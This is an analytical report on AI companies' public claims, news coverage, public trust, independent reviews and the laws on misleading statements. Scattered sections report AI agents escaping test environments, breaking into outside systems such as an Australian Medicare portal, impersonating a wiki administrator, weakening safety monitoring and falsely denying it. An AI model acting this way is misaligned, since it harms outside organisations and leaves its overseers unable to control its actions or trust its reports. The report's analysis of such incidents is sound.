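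Modesty could have prevented some of these claims, though it corrected none of them. Weil could have asked Bloom what "open" meant before posting. A year later OpenAI was more careful, describing its manuscripts as raw research data and warning that some unchecked results might contain errors. These warnings didn't help anyone find the wrong sign, but they made the withdrawals less damaging because OpenAI had told readers to expect mistakes, whereas Weil had presented his ten solutions as fact.

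Publishing everything at once can also make checking harder. Álvaro Lozano-Robledo, a mathematician at the University of Connecticut, found even the roughly 40-page list of summaries overwhelming. *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (Information Age, 2026), written by a mathematician, describes a colleague who tried to read the paper on one of his favorite problems and found it unintelligible. About 400 of the manuscripts had no Lean code. If a specialist needs two weeks to check each one, checking them all would take one person about 15 years. OpenAI made the papers public but left most of the checking to people it didn't pay.

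After the September backlash, OpenAI helped set up an independent advisory group of mathematicians. The group asked AI companies to publish results promptly and disclose the model, prompts and computing they used. It also urged them not to turn breakthroughs into marketing, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. OpenAI followed part of this advice in October. It gave the number of problems attempted and estimated the computing used, but Leech and colleagues found that only ten of the proofs came with their prompts. Without the other prompts, outsiders can check whether a proof is correct but can't easily tell how much help the model had.

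## News coverage and public trust in AI companies

Mathematicians exposed OpenAI's false claim about the Erdős problems within days, but few people read Thomas Bloom's website. Most people learn from the news what AI companies claim and whether the claims are true. Reporters choose which announcements to cover and whom to ask about them, so they can either spread a developer's promotion or scrutinize it.

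### Whom reporters quote

Complaints that AI companies dominate news about AI predate ChatGPT. *An Industry-Led Debate* (Brennen, Howard and Nielsen, 2018) analyzed eight months of coverage in six British news outlets. Nearly 60% of the articles were about new industry products, announcements and initiatives, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry and industry sources* (2018). Reporters rarely asked whether AI was the best solution to the problem it was supposed to solve. A third of the distinct sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. The Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* describes similarly optimistic technology news in Canada.

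*Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence* (Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker, 2025) covers 1,588 articles from eight newspapers in the United States, Britain, Germany and Switzerland, all published in the two years before ChatGPT's release. Eleven trained coders read the articles and recorded who offered each interpretation of AI, for example as a boost to the economy or a threat to privacy. Journalists offered 62.6% of these interpretations, business people 13.4%, scientists 11.5% and politicians 3.2%.

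The researchers also had software identify the speakers, and it ranked politicians first, with 32.8%. The software had counted people who were named in the articles but weren't interpreting AI. Software can cover far more articles than human readers can, but it can make errors of this kind.

*Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence* (Barakat, 2024) examined AI stories that The New York Times published between January and March 2024. Of the people quoted, 67% worked in the commercial technology industry. Barakat also noticed that the newspaper called people from companies "AI experts" but called a Berkeley professor an "outside expert".

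| Study | Coverage | What the researchers counted | Share from industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brennen and colleagues | Six British outlets, eight months | Distinct sources | 33% |
| Zai and colleagues | Eight newspapers in four countries, 2020–22 | Interpretations by anyone except journalists | 36% |
| Barakat | The New York Times, early 2024 | People quoted | 67% |

The researchers counted different things in different newspapers, so these figures don't show that industry's share doubled. Barakat doesn't say how many articles the sample contained. People who work in the industry may also criticize it, as the employees who spoke to Axios in November 2026 did.

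### How often anyone tests a company's claims

*Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) came closer to measuring whether reporters questioned what companies said, which a count of quotations can't show. It studied 208 articles that The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal published between July 2021 and June 2022. Three graduate students recorded whether each article emphasized AI's benefits or its costs, and whether the people it cited had a stake in the product under discussion. A university researcher who had helped build the product counted as having a stake.

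| People the article cited | Articles | Mainly benefits | Mainly costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only people with a stake | 52 | 71% | 21% |
| People with a stake and others | 115 | 46% | 32% |
| Only others, or nobody | 41 | 12% | 71% |

A quarter of the articles therefore cited only people with a stake in the product. An article's subject may explain both its sources and its tone, so an independent voice may not be what makes an article more critical. A reporter writing about a new translation app will naturally call its makers, while one writing about biased police software will look for its victims. A better test would compare articles about the same announcement.

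Reporters can also challenge a company without quoting a critic. In The New York Times, 38% of the articles that cited only people with a stake still emphasized costs, because the reporters added their own criticism. In The Wall Street Journal the figure was 7%.

Vicsek and colleagues found little grand language about AI in these three newspapers, and what they did find was often limited to a sentence or two connected to someone from the industry. Articles more often said that AI had fallen short of earlier promises, and one in The New York Times called IBM's Watson a "sobering example" of technological hype. The newspapers were therefore not simply repeating developers' claims. But they employ specialist technology reporters, and the study didn't cover television or social media, where many people get their news.

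### More warnings, in news that is negative anyway

Newspapers now write more about AI's dangers. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) cites a study of New York Times coverage from 1986 to 2016, which found that ethical concerns became more prominent toward the end of that period. However, only five of the 208 articles that Vicsek and colleagues studied mentioned mass unemployment, and few mentioned a threat to humanity's existence. By contrast, *Artificial Intelligence in 2024* describes US coverage full of fears about disinformation, lost jobs, biased algorithms, environmental costs and existential risk. Lee and Park (2026), in *Framing Generative AI*, found that The New York Times and The Wall Street Journal attributed responsibility for AI's ethical problems to society more often than to individuals.

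Critical coverage can still help developers. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* summarizes a study by João Magalhães and Rik Smit of newspapers in the United States, the Netherlands and Brazil between June 2020 and September 2023. They found less hype than critics had assumed, but the newspapers presented AI as inevitable, even when comparing it to nuclear weapons. Magalhães argues that this served large technology companies. A reader who thinks nobody can stop AI has little reason to support slowing it down. The argument is plausible, but the study didn't examine readers, so it can't show that anyone drew this conclusion.

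The largest recent study also complicates the idea that reporters have turned against AI. In *The Many Morals of AI*, Piper and Pearman (2026) collected 8,924 English-language articles about AI, published between January 2022 and September 2024 by twelve news organizations in North America, China, India and the Middle East. For comparison, they added 4,000 articles from the same search that were mainly about other topics. They used two language models to identify each article's tone and the moral a reader might take from it.

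| Region | Negative articles about AI | Negative articles about other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| North America | 33.1% | 40.8% |
| The other three regions | 12.8–14.7% | 14.9–24.5% |

North American news about AI was more than twice as negative as AI news elsewhere, but less negative than North American news about other subjects. When a developer complains of hostile coverage, that coverage may just reflect the usual tone of American news.

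Piper and Pearman also found that North American articles about AI were 15.1 percentage points more likely to carry a cautionary moral, such as a lesson about risk or greed. The gap fell to 5 points when they compared articles with the same tone. This adjustment may hide part of the difference they wanted to measure, since an article may be negative because it describes a danger of AI. The comparison with other subjects doesn't have this problem, so it is the stronger evidence.

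News coverage of AI also differs between regions for political reasons. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* describes a study of Chinese state-aligned media that found national pride and optimism but almost no mention of risk. Favorable coverage can reflect government control, so it is poor evidence that a country's AI is safe.

### What attention brings

Heavy news coverage of AI might speed up development by attracting investors and rivals, or restrain it by attracting reporters and lawmakers. *Artificial Intelligence in 2024* concludes that US coverage has both effects, encouraging investment while calling for regulation. But its evidence is a set of themes identified in news articles, which can show what journalists wrote, not how investors or lawmakers responded.

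The timing of investment gives some support to the idea that attention attracts money. Vicsek and colleagues counted articles about AI in the three newspapers they studied and found that coverage peaked in 2019, declined, and then surged in 2023 after ChatGPT's release. According to Stanford University's AI Index, total private investment in AI fell in 2023, but investment in generative AI, which produces text and images, grew nearly eightfold to about $25 billion. Investors put more money into the products in the headlines, though they could also see that millions of people were using them.

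Lawmakers sometimes act without a surge in news coverage. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, when the three American newspapers were writing less about AI than they had two years earlier. The proposal had no specific rules for general-purpose models like the one behind ChatGPT. In June 2023, a month after Sam Altman testified before a US Senate committee, the European Parliament voted to add duties for developers of such models. The testimony and the vote both followed the surge in coverage, but they also followed the release of ChatGPT, which legislators could try themselves.

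An older case more clearly separates the effect of news coverage from the effect of the event itself. In December 2015 The Guardian reported that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, was using data taken from Facebook users, and Congress did not summon Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. In March 2018 The Guardian's sister paper and The New York Times published a whistleblower's account that drew worldwide attention, and Zuckerberg testified before Congress less than four weeks later. Cambridge Analytica had obtained the data years earlier, so the misuse alone can't explain the timing of the hearing. But the whistleblower also supplied new evidence, so the amount of coverage may not have been the only cause.

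AI companies' own announcements can cause a similar reaction, as Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview did, so publicity can bring a developer both customers and restrictions.

Newspapers also influence which harms researchers know about. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) notes that many of the sources in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI caused or nearly caused harm, are newspaper articles. If reporters pay more attention to AI, the number of recorded incidents will rise even if AI does no more harm. Harms that reporters overlook may never enter the records that officials consult.

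News coverage also tends to focus on a few famous people and companies. The Oxford Internet Institute noted that 12% of the British articles mentioned Elon Musk. Barakat found that The New York Times treated some actors as heroes and others as villains, for example in stories about the rivalry between Anthropic and OpenAI. By contrast, Vicsek and colleagues found that only eight of 208 articles cited an activist.

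In Piper and Pearman's study of North American articles on AI, those that mentioned politics, law, media or entertainment were the most negative, while those about healthcare, finance and retail were more positive. A fake video of a politician is an obvious news story, but a faulty program that wrongly accuses people of benefit fraud, as Michigan's did, may harm thousands before a reporter notices. So a developer whose product makes headlines may face intense scrutiny while a little-known supplier of government software faces almost none.

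### What polls ask about AI

In a poll that AP-NORC published in October 2026, 64% of Americans, including majorities of both main parties, said AI was developing too fast, and 8% said too slowly. The result shows broad unease but not which restrictions people would accept, because "too fast" can mean too fast for schools, for workers or for safety researchers.

In November 2026 Our World in Data compared five surveys and found more Americans negative than positive about AI in every one. Question wording can change a poll's result, so agreement among differently worded surveys makes the finding more reliable. In a Quinnipiac University poll it cited from that September, 73% of respondents were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. People can say they are concerned about many things at once, so this doesn't mean that extinction worries them most.

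Ipsos surveyed 32 countries in 2026 and found that people in Asia and Latin America were more excited about AI, while people in Europe and North America were more nervous. News coverage differs between regions in roughly the same way, but this doesn't show that newspapers created the difference in attitudes. People in a country where incomes are rising quickly may welcome new technology for reasons unrelated to the press, and editors may share their readers' optimism.

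### What people mean when they trust a company

Polls about AI in general are a poor guide to trust in developers, because a person can like using a chatbot and still distrust the company that makes it. In an early attempt to measure that trust directly, Zhang and Dafoe surveyed 2,000 Americans in June 2018 about their confidence in various organizations to manage AI in the public's best interests. *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) reports that 41% had a fair amount or a great deal of confidence in technology companies, compared with 26% for the federal government.

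Respondents in 2018 had less confidence in each big technology company named in the survey than in "tech companies" as a group. Facebook ranked lowest of all, with more than four in ten people having no confidence in it to develop AI. A developer could therefore cite a favorable poll about the industry even if people distrusted that developer. The researchers also asked about OpenAI, but it was so obscure then that they had to explain what it was, and they classed it as a nonprofit, so its rating doesn't show what people think of the company now that it sells ChatGPT.

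*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) used answers from 1,099 Americans in the 2023 AI, Morality and Sentience survey. On a scale from 1 (not at all) to 7 (very much), trust in companies as one part of AI systems averaged 3.42, and trust in governments averaged 3.09. Both are below the midpoint of 4.

The survey also asked whether people trusted the creators of large language models, with OpenAI as the example, to "put safety over profits". Bullock and colleagues scored "no" as 1, "not sure" as 4 and "yes" as 7, and report an average of 3.19 and a standard deviation (a measure of how widely answers vary) of 2.40. Only one mix of answers fits both figures, with about 49% saying no, 22% saying yes and 29% not sure. The average alone could also describe a public that was mostly undecided.

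These two surveys can't establish a trend because their questions differed. Zhang and Dafoe asked about managing AI in the public interest, while the 2023 survey covered trust in companies and their priorities. The percentages would probably have differed even if opinions had stayed the same.

Trust in AI companies matters partly because it is related to support for regulation. Bullock and colleagues measured support for slowing AI down with questions about public campaigns and government rules. People whose trust in AI companies was one standard deviation higher scored 0.27 standard deviations lower on this measure, after controlling for trust in government, trust in AI and personal characteristics. The difference fell to 0.14 when the researchers also controlled for how dangerous people thought AI was. Perceived danger was a much stronger predictor, at 0.49. A company that wants to avoid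 regulation would therefore seem to gain more by persuading people that AI is safe than by improving its own image, though a one-time survey can't show that changing either belief would change support for regulation.

In *From tools to thieves* (2025), Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues asked more than 12,000 Americans between May 2023 and August 2024 to complete the sentence "AI is like…" and explain their answer. They then used software to score how warm, capable and human each comparison made AI seem. Comparing AI to a friend, for instance, makes it seem more human than comparing it to a library. Over that period, warmth scores rose 41% and human-likeness scores rose 34%. People who chose warmer comparisons also trusted AI more.

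This warming happened while polls still showed widespread concern. Both findings can be true, because someone may find a chatbot friendly and still worry about what AI will do to jobs or elections. But a friendly chatbot could lead people to trust its answers too much, whatever they think of its maker.

### Whether talk of extinction distracts people

Some critics argue that warnings about human extinction draw attention away from harms that AI already causes, such as discrimination and fake pornography. If they are right, developers could use frightening predictions to escape criticism of their current products. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the critics' claim in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*.

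Some participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that differences in writing wouldn't affect the results. Participants then judged whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how serious they would be.

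The table shows how the extinction headlines changed ratings compared with the control group. An asterisk marks results that were not statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for the number of tests they ran.

| What participants rated | Scale | First result | Repeat in June 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18 | +0.12* |
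| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | +0.36* | +0.07* |
| Impact of immediate harm, if it happened | 1–10 | −0.42* | +0.11* |

The headlines made people more worried about extinction but did not consistently make them less worried about present harms. Participants in every group thought AI more likely to cause immediate harm than a catastrophe. Only one result favors the critics, a fall of 0.42 in how serious immediate harm seemed to participants. It narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance and did not recur when the researchers repeated the test with more people.

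The experiments tested a narrower question than the one critics raised. A participant can rate every danger highly, but newspapers have limited space and legislatures have limited time. Extinction could crowd other harms out of a congressional hearing even if voters still cared about them. The participants also saw the headlines only once and answered soon afterward, whereas the public has heard such warnings for years.

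People can also worry about a danger without acting on it. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that warnings of extinction have failed to produce lasting public action. They suggest this is because people avoid thinking about death, find exponential growth hard to imagine and can't connect extinction to their own lives. They argue that hearing about lost jobs, damaged relationships and mental health makes people more concerned, and report support for this from a test of messages on 1,063 people.

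Both papers suggest that familiar harms worry people more than extinction does. This counts against the theory that a developer can easily direct public anger toward a distant future. It also makes extinction a strange advertising theme for a company trying to win over ordinary voters, although it may still impress investors.

### Why promotion and distrust can grow together

AI companies have promoted their products far more since 2022, and many Americans now distrust them, but the timing doesn't fit well with the idea that hype destroys trust. The Pew Research Center regularly asks Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more excited or more concerned. The share who were more concerned than excited rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023. It then barely changed, and was 50% in 2025, although promotion had continued to grow.

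Trust has risen on one measure. Gallup and Bentley University found that the share of Americans who trusted businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly rose from 21% in 2023 to 31% in 2025. The question covers every business that uses AI, including banks and shops, so it is weak evidence of trust in AI developers. But the rise shows that distrust doesn't always grow with advertising.

The jump in public worry in 2023 has too many possible causes to blame on promotion. Within a few months, millions of people tried ChatGPT, newspapers wrote about it constantly, and well-known scientists warned that AI might end humanity. Students began handing in AI-written essays. Any of these could have worried people even if no company had exaggerated.

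Distrust of technology companies also began before the chatbots. Zhang and Dafoe cite research showing that Americans' feelings about these companies had worsened sharply since 2015. They found low confidence in Facebook in a July 2017 pilot survey, well before the Cambridge Analytica scandal became major news. In the 2023 survey, people who distrusted AI companies also tended to distrust the government's role in AI, with a correlation of 0.68 (1 would be a perfect match). Some distrust of AI developers may therefore reflect a general suspicion of powerful institutions.

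Knowles and Richards (2021), in *The Sanction of Authority*, attribute public distrust of AI to the absence of visible regulation. They argue that ordinary people can't assess every AI system that affects them, so they have to rely on rules and on authorities that punish companies for breaking them. People who can't see these rules being enforced have good reason to be distrustful, however modestly companies speak. The argument is theoretical, but researchers could test it by tracking trust before and after a country begins to enforce an AI law.

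Trust can also appear to fall when nobody has changed their mind. Suppose 30 of 100 people trust AI companies, 30 distrust them and 40 have no opinion. ChatGPT then makes AI famous, and 10 of the undecided people decide to trust the companies and 30 to distrust them. Trust among people with an opinion has fallen from 50% to 40%, although more people trust the companies than before. This could easily have happened with AI, because in 2018 about one person in five answered "don't know" when Zhang and Dafoe asked about less familiar organizations.

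Public distrust may also lead companies to promote themselves more. Gary Marcus offered this explanation for the warnings that AI companies gave before selling shares. A company that sees its reputation falling has a reason to buy advertisements and give interviews.

Finally, people may trust an AI company less because they have learned something true about it. OpenAI has admitted that its agents broke into other organizations' systems, and a person who trusted the company less after hearing this would be responding to evidence.

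In the 2023 survey, Americans who reported more contact with AI and with news about it trusted AI companies more, with a correlation of 0.41. That contact may have raised their trust, or they may have sought out AI because they already liked it. Surveying the same people before and after a launch would show more about the effect of promotion, but people who follow AI news closely would still differ from those who ignore it. A company could find out whether promotion changes trust by showing its advertisements in some randomly chosen cities and not in others, then publishing how trust changed in both.

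## Outside testing and legal limits on what developers say

People who distrust a company may still believe a claim that someone independent has checked. Outsiders now check some of what AI developers say about themselves, and laws punish some false statements. The law deals with exaggerated claims more easily than with omissions, so outside checks matter most for information a developer would rather not disclose.

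### Claims that an outsider can verify

The idea behind these checks goes back to 2020, when Brundage, Avin and colleagues called for verifiable claims. To support these, they proposed outside audits, rewards for people who find faults, shared records of accidents, and logs that let an investigator reconstruct what a system did. An auditor can test a claim such as "We scan all our staff's conversations with the model for signs of sabotage" only if the company shares the scans.

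The testing group METR has reviewed Anthropic's safety claims in this way since 2025. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined the company's argument that the risk of sabotage by two Claude models was very low but not negligible. Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts, answered written questions and let METR interview employees. METR's questions helped the company notice that its staff had misunderstood each other about whether its training might make a model's written reasoning harder to monitor.

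An outside review can also change what a company says in public. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the company had not adequately supported this claim. In May METR (2026) wrote that it expected Anthropic to revise the public version of its risk report accordingly. By August the company rated the risk "low" rather than "very low".

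### The October 2026 review

In August, Anthropic published its 186-page *Risk Report* (2026). One section covers misalignment, where an AI pursues goals its developers didn't intend. Anthropic bases its argument there on eight main claims, including that severe, widespread and unnoticed misalignment is very unlikely. It rated the overall risk "low", up from "very low" in its previous report, as a security blogger noted in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

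Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument on behalf of METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions after hearing the company's comments.

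Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to the company's safeguards and alignment training. Their agreement is not very reassuring, because the models become more capable every few months.

METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would have revealed a higher risk. Suppose that 10 of every 100 models are dangerously misaligned. If one developer's checks catch nine of those ten, 91 models pass and one of them is dangerous. If a second developer's checks catch only three, 97 pass and seven of them are dangerous. Both developers could truthfully say that their tests found nothing wrong with a model that passed, but the second developer's model would be more than six times as likely to be dangerous.

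The reviewers also read examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, which led them to think that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had good security reasons to withhold the examples, but anyone who relied on the public version would have trusted the monitoring too much. The reviewers had a similar problem with the internal report, since they could find gaps in it but not facts that Anthropic had left out.

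### More access, less published evidence

A separate METR team of four researchers saw much more during 11 weeks at Anthropic, where they studied how much AI was speeding up the company's own research (Mother Jones, *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?*, 2026). They saw test scores for unreleased models and interviewed staff, but neither asked for nor received access to the models themselves (Brinsa, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, 2026).

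Different readers had by then received different accounts of the speedup.

| Document | Intended reader | Description of the speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's public report, August | Anyone | Significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2" |
| The private version | METR | Probably just under 2, though plausibly more |
| Anthropic's amended prospectus, shortly before METR's findings | Investors | The company "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatic acceleration |
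| METR's findings, November 5 | Anyone | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

These descriptions don't all measure the same thing, since Anthropic's August figures concern the pace of its research, while METR estimated how quickly the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks. Still, the public report was less informative than it could have been, because "less than two" could lead readers to imagine a speedup of 1.2. METR calculated that one of the main indicators in the private version implied a speedup of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

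The statement to investors comes from *Iron Makes Iron* (2026), whose author works at OpenAI. It was more alarming than the August report, perhaps because securities law is strict about prospectuses. But it came more than two months later, and AI may have sped up the work further by then.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low. It also found it plausible that those models had already crossed an early-warning threshold.

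Outsiders can't check much of this reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could provide "a roadmap for others to go faster", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

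McCandlish's defense is a good reason to withhold a training method but a weaker reason to withhold test scores, because readers can't learn from scores how to achieve the same progress. METR wrote that the redactions left readers relying on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

Evaluators' independence is also a problem. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would receive access similar to an employee's, and said evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate. But Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays another of its evaluators, the consulting firm Accenture, with which it already runs a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that labs should not choose firms with which they have significant commercial ties.

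METR has no comparable business with Anthropic, but it can't do this work unless the company gives it access. METR's published criticisms are evidence that fear of losing access hasn't silenced it so far, although outsiders can't tell what it might have written if that access were guaranteed.

### Grades and weakened pledges

Reviewers without inside access can still compare companies' publications with their earlier promises. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), released in July, graded nine developers. Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

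All three leaders earned their best marks for sharing information, with a B+ for Anthropic and a B− for the other two. For existential safety, which concerns preparation for the most extreme dangers, Anthropic and OpenAI received a D+ and Google DeepMind a D. The institute organized the 2023 letter calling for a pause in large AI experiments, so a developer could reasonably object to its choice of categories. Still, the grades are a reason not to assume a company is careful just because it shares a lot of information.

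The Future of Life Institute's most important finding, which doesn't depend on its grades, was that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached agreed danger levels. Some now made a pause conditional on what competitors did. Axios observed in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had built a lasting replacement.

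A company can honestly report that it follows its safety policy if it is free to rewrite the policy first. Zvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* calls the rewritten document a plan of action rather than a set of commitments, because Anthropic can change it at any time. An auditor can still check whether the company followed its plan, but the check is less useful when nobody can hold the company to that plan.

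### Companies that reported their own incidents

By October 16, 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune. Most dated from May or June, so the public often learned of them months later. *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (Moody, 2026) describes one in which OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board to cooperate on tasks. At one point they impersonated its administrator by replacing a letter in the name with a nearly identical Cyrillic one. OpenAI had apparently known about this for many months.

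In June an OpenAI agent broke into a portal for data from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The government didn't learn of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to an article in the magazine Information Age on the government's plans for tougher AI rules.

OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face in July also surprised officials. On August 18 the company said it would slow model development while it overhauled its research and training systems, according to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026). In October OpenAI disclosed two cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so.

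In July, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which Claude had gained access to outside organizations' systems. It had found them by searching about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search had missed some records. Outside scrutiny exposed the error in August, when Anthropic had to gather material for METR and noticed the missed records, which contained a fourth incident. The company then searched about 481 million records and found no other incidents as serious.

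Companies can report an incident promptly and still play down its meaning. Claude broke into real systems during tests that a setup error had connected to the internet. In a letter to Congress, Anthropic called these incidents "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration". The setup error explains how Claude reached the systems, but not why it broke into them. Anthropic later retreated from the letter's explanation, according to Zvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, which reproduces an exchange between Amodei and a critic, Nathan Calvin. Amodei agreed that the company could have handled the letter better.

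### Whether candor is punished

The European Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as December 2026, Reuters reported on December 4, citing Bloomberg. Both companies had disclosed that their agents had left test environments and hacked other systems. A lab that kept similar incidents secret would have avoided this attention.

But officials had reasons to act besides the disclosures. The agents had entered other organizations' systems, and those organizations might have complained anyway. Australia's objection to the delay also gives companies a reason to report sooner. The Commission had not yet fined any company over these incidents, so the investigations are weak evidence of how Europe treats candor.

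Critics had similarly mixed reactions. Zvi's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* calls the labs' reports on misalignment "good things" but finds their contents alarming. It also discusses David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports and resigned because he thought AI companies weren't being nearly careful enough. A company can describe a danger honestly in a system card and then do too little about it.

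How regulators and customers respond to an incident affects a lab's incentive to disclose it. Suppose an incident would cost a lab $10 million in penalties and lost business if the lab reported it promptly, and $30 million if someone else exposed it later. A lab that cares only about money will report it if the chance of exposure is greater than one in three. If regulators double the cost of being exposed to $60 million, the lab will report it if that chance is greater than one in six. Halving the cost of prompt reporting to $5 million instead would have the same effect.

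Since 1976, pilots in the United States have been able to report safety problems confidentially to NASA. The Federal Aviation Administration generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that they report within ten days, but not for crimes or accidents. AI regulators could similarly treat promptly reported mistakes more leniently without excusing serious harm. Outside inspectors and protected whistleblowers would also help by making exposure more likely.

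### Exaggerated abilities

US law is clearest about companies that exaggerate what they sell. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act bans deceptive business practices. The FTC considers a claim deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their decision. Advertisers must also have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before they make it. This rule, like Thais's definition of hype, covers untested claims that turn out to be true.

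The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) polices similar claims when companies make them to investors.

| Company and regulator | Claim | What the regulator alleged | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoNotPay, FTC | It sold "the world's first robot lawyer" | It had not tested whether the service matched a human lawyer | $193,000 and a notice to customers |
| Workado, FTC | Its software detected AI-written text with 98% accuracy | A test on general text found 53% | It must have evidence for future claims and notify customers |
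| Delphia, SEC | It used clients' data in AI that guided investments | It had not built this ability | $225,000 penalty |
| Presto Automation, SEC | Its AI removed the need for people to take drive-through orders | Most orders needed human help | An order to stop violating the law, with no fine |

All four companies settled between 2024 and 2025, so no court tested the allegations. The penalties were tiny compared with a large lab's revenue, and none of the companies was building the most advanced models. But the DoNotPay case shows that comparing an AI with a human professional can count as a factual claim. The developer of Heron, the imaginary bug-fixing model, would take a similar risk by saying that Heron "does the work of a senior engineer". A vaguer boast, such as "our most amazing model yet", is usually safe because courts assume that customers don't take such praise literally.

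Consumer law restricts understatement much less than exaggeration. Customers who buy a tool sold as a typing checker and find that it is good at fixing bugs have little to complain about. The FTC could object if the developer hid a fault or a danger, but it has no general power to make a company advertise everything its product can do.

### Misleading statements about catastrophe

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, forbids developers of the most advanced models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from those models or about how the developers manage it. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident through specified dangers such as help with biological weapons. Companies with annual revenue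 above $500 million face penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

This wording covers alarming statements as well as reassuring ones, so a developer that invented a catastrophic danger to make its model sound impressive could also break the law. That partly answers the complaint that developers use fear as advertising. Such a case would be hard to win, though, because SB 53 exempts statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. The exemption protects most honest forecasts, even if they turn out to be wrong.

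The law also requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and to publish a report with each new model. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, has similar rules but gives developers 72 hours to report incidents. It sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

Many worrying incidents fall outside these reporting duties. California's definition covers cases where developers lose control of a model and someone is injured or killed, and some where a model deceives its own developer to get around controls. On the known facts, the Medicare breach doesn't obviously fit either description, and a report to California would not have informed Australia anyway. OpenAI's monitoring cases come closer, but deception counts only if it shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

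Legal duties to keep promises can also lead companies to promise less. Calvin accused Anthropic of creating a separate "frontier compliance framework" that was weaker than its main safety policy and contained no binding rules on how it uses models internally. Amodei defended this as necessary for flexibility. A company may reasonably hesitate to make an ambitious plan legally binding, because it could be fined for failing at something its rivals never attempted. But the public is then left with an enforceable promise that is less useful than the company's original plan.

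### What investors must hear

SEC Rule 10b-5 forbids companies from telling investors lies about important facts, or half-truths that leave out something needed to make a statement accurate. The rule applies to private companies as well as listed ones, but requires proof that the company acted knowingly or recklessly. In 2024 the US Supreme Court ruled in *Macquarie v. Moab* that silence alone doesn't violate this part of the rule. A lab may therefore be liable if it tells investors "our model can't write working attacks" when it can, but may not be if it never discusses the subject.

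Companies have less freedom to leave facts out of a prospectus. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act, investors can sue over a false statement or a missing required fact without proving that the company meant to deceive them. SEC rules require the company to describe the main factors that make its shares risky. They also discourage generic warnings and require a short summary if the risk section is longer than 15 pages. The risk section in Anthropic's filing of October 26 exceeded that length by 78 pages.

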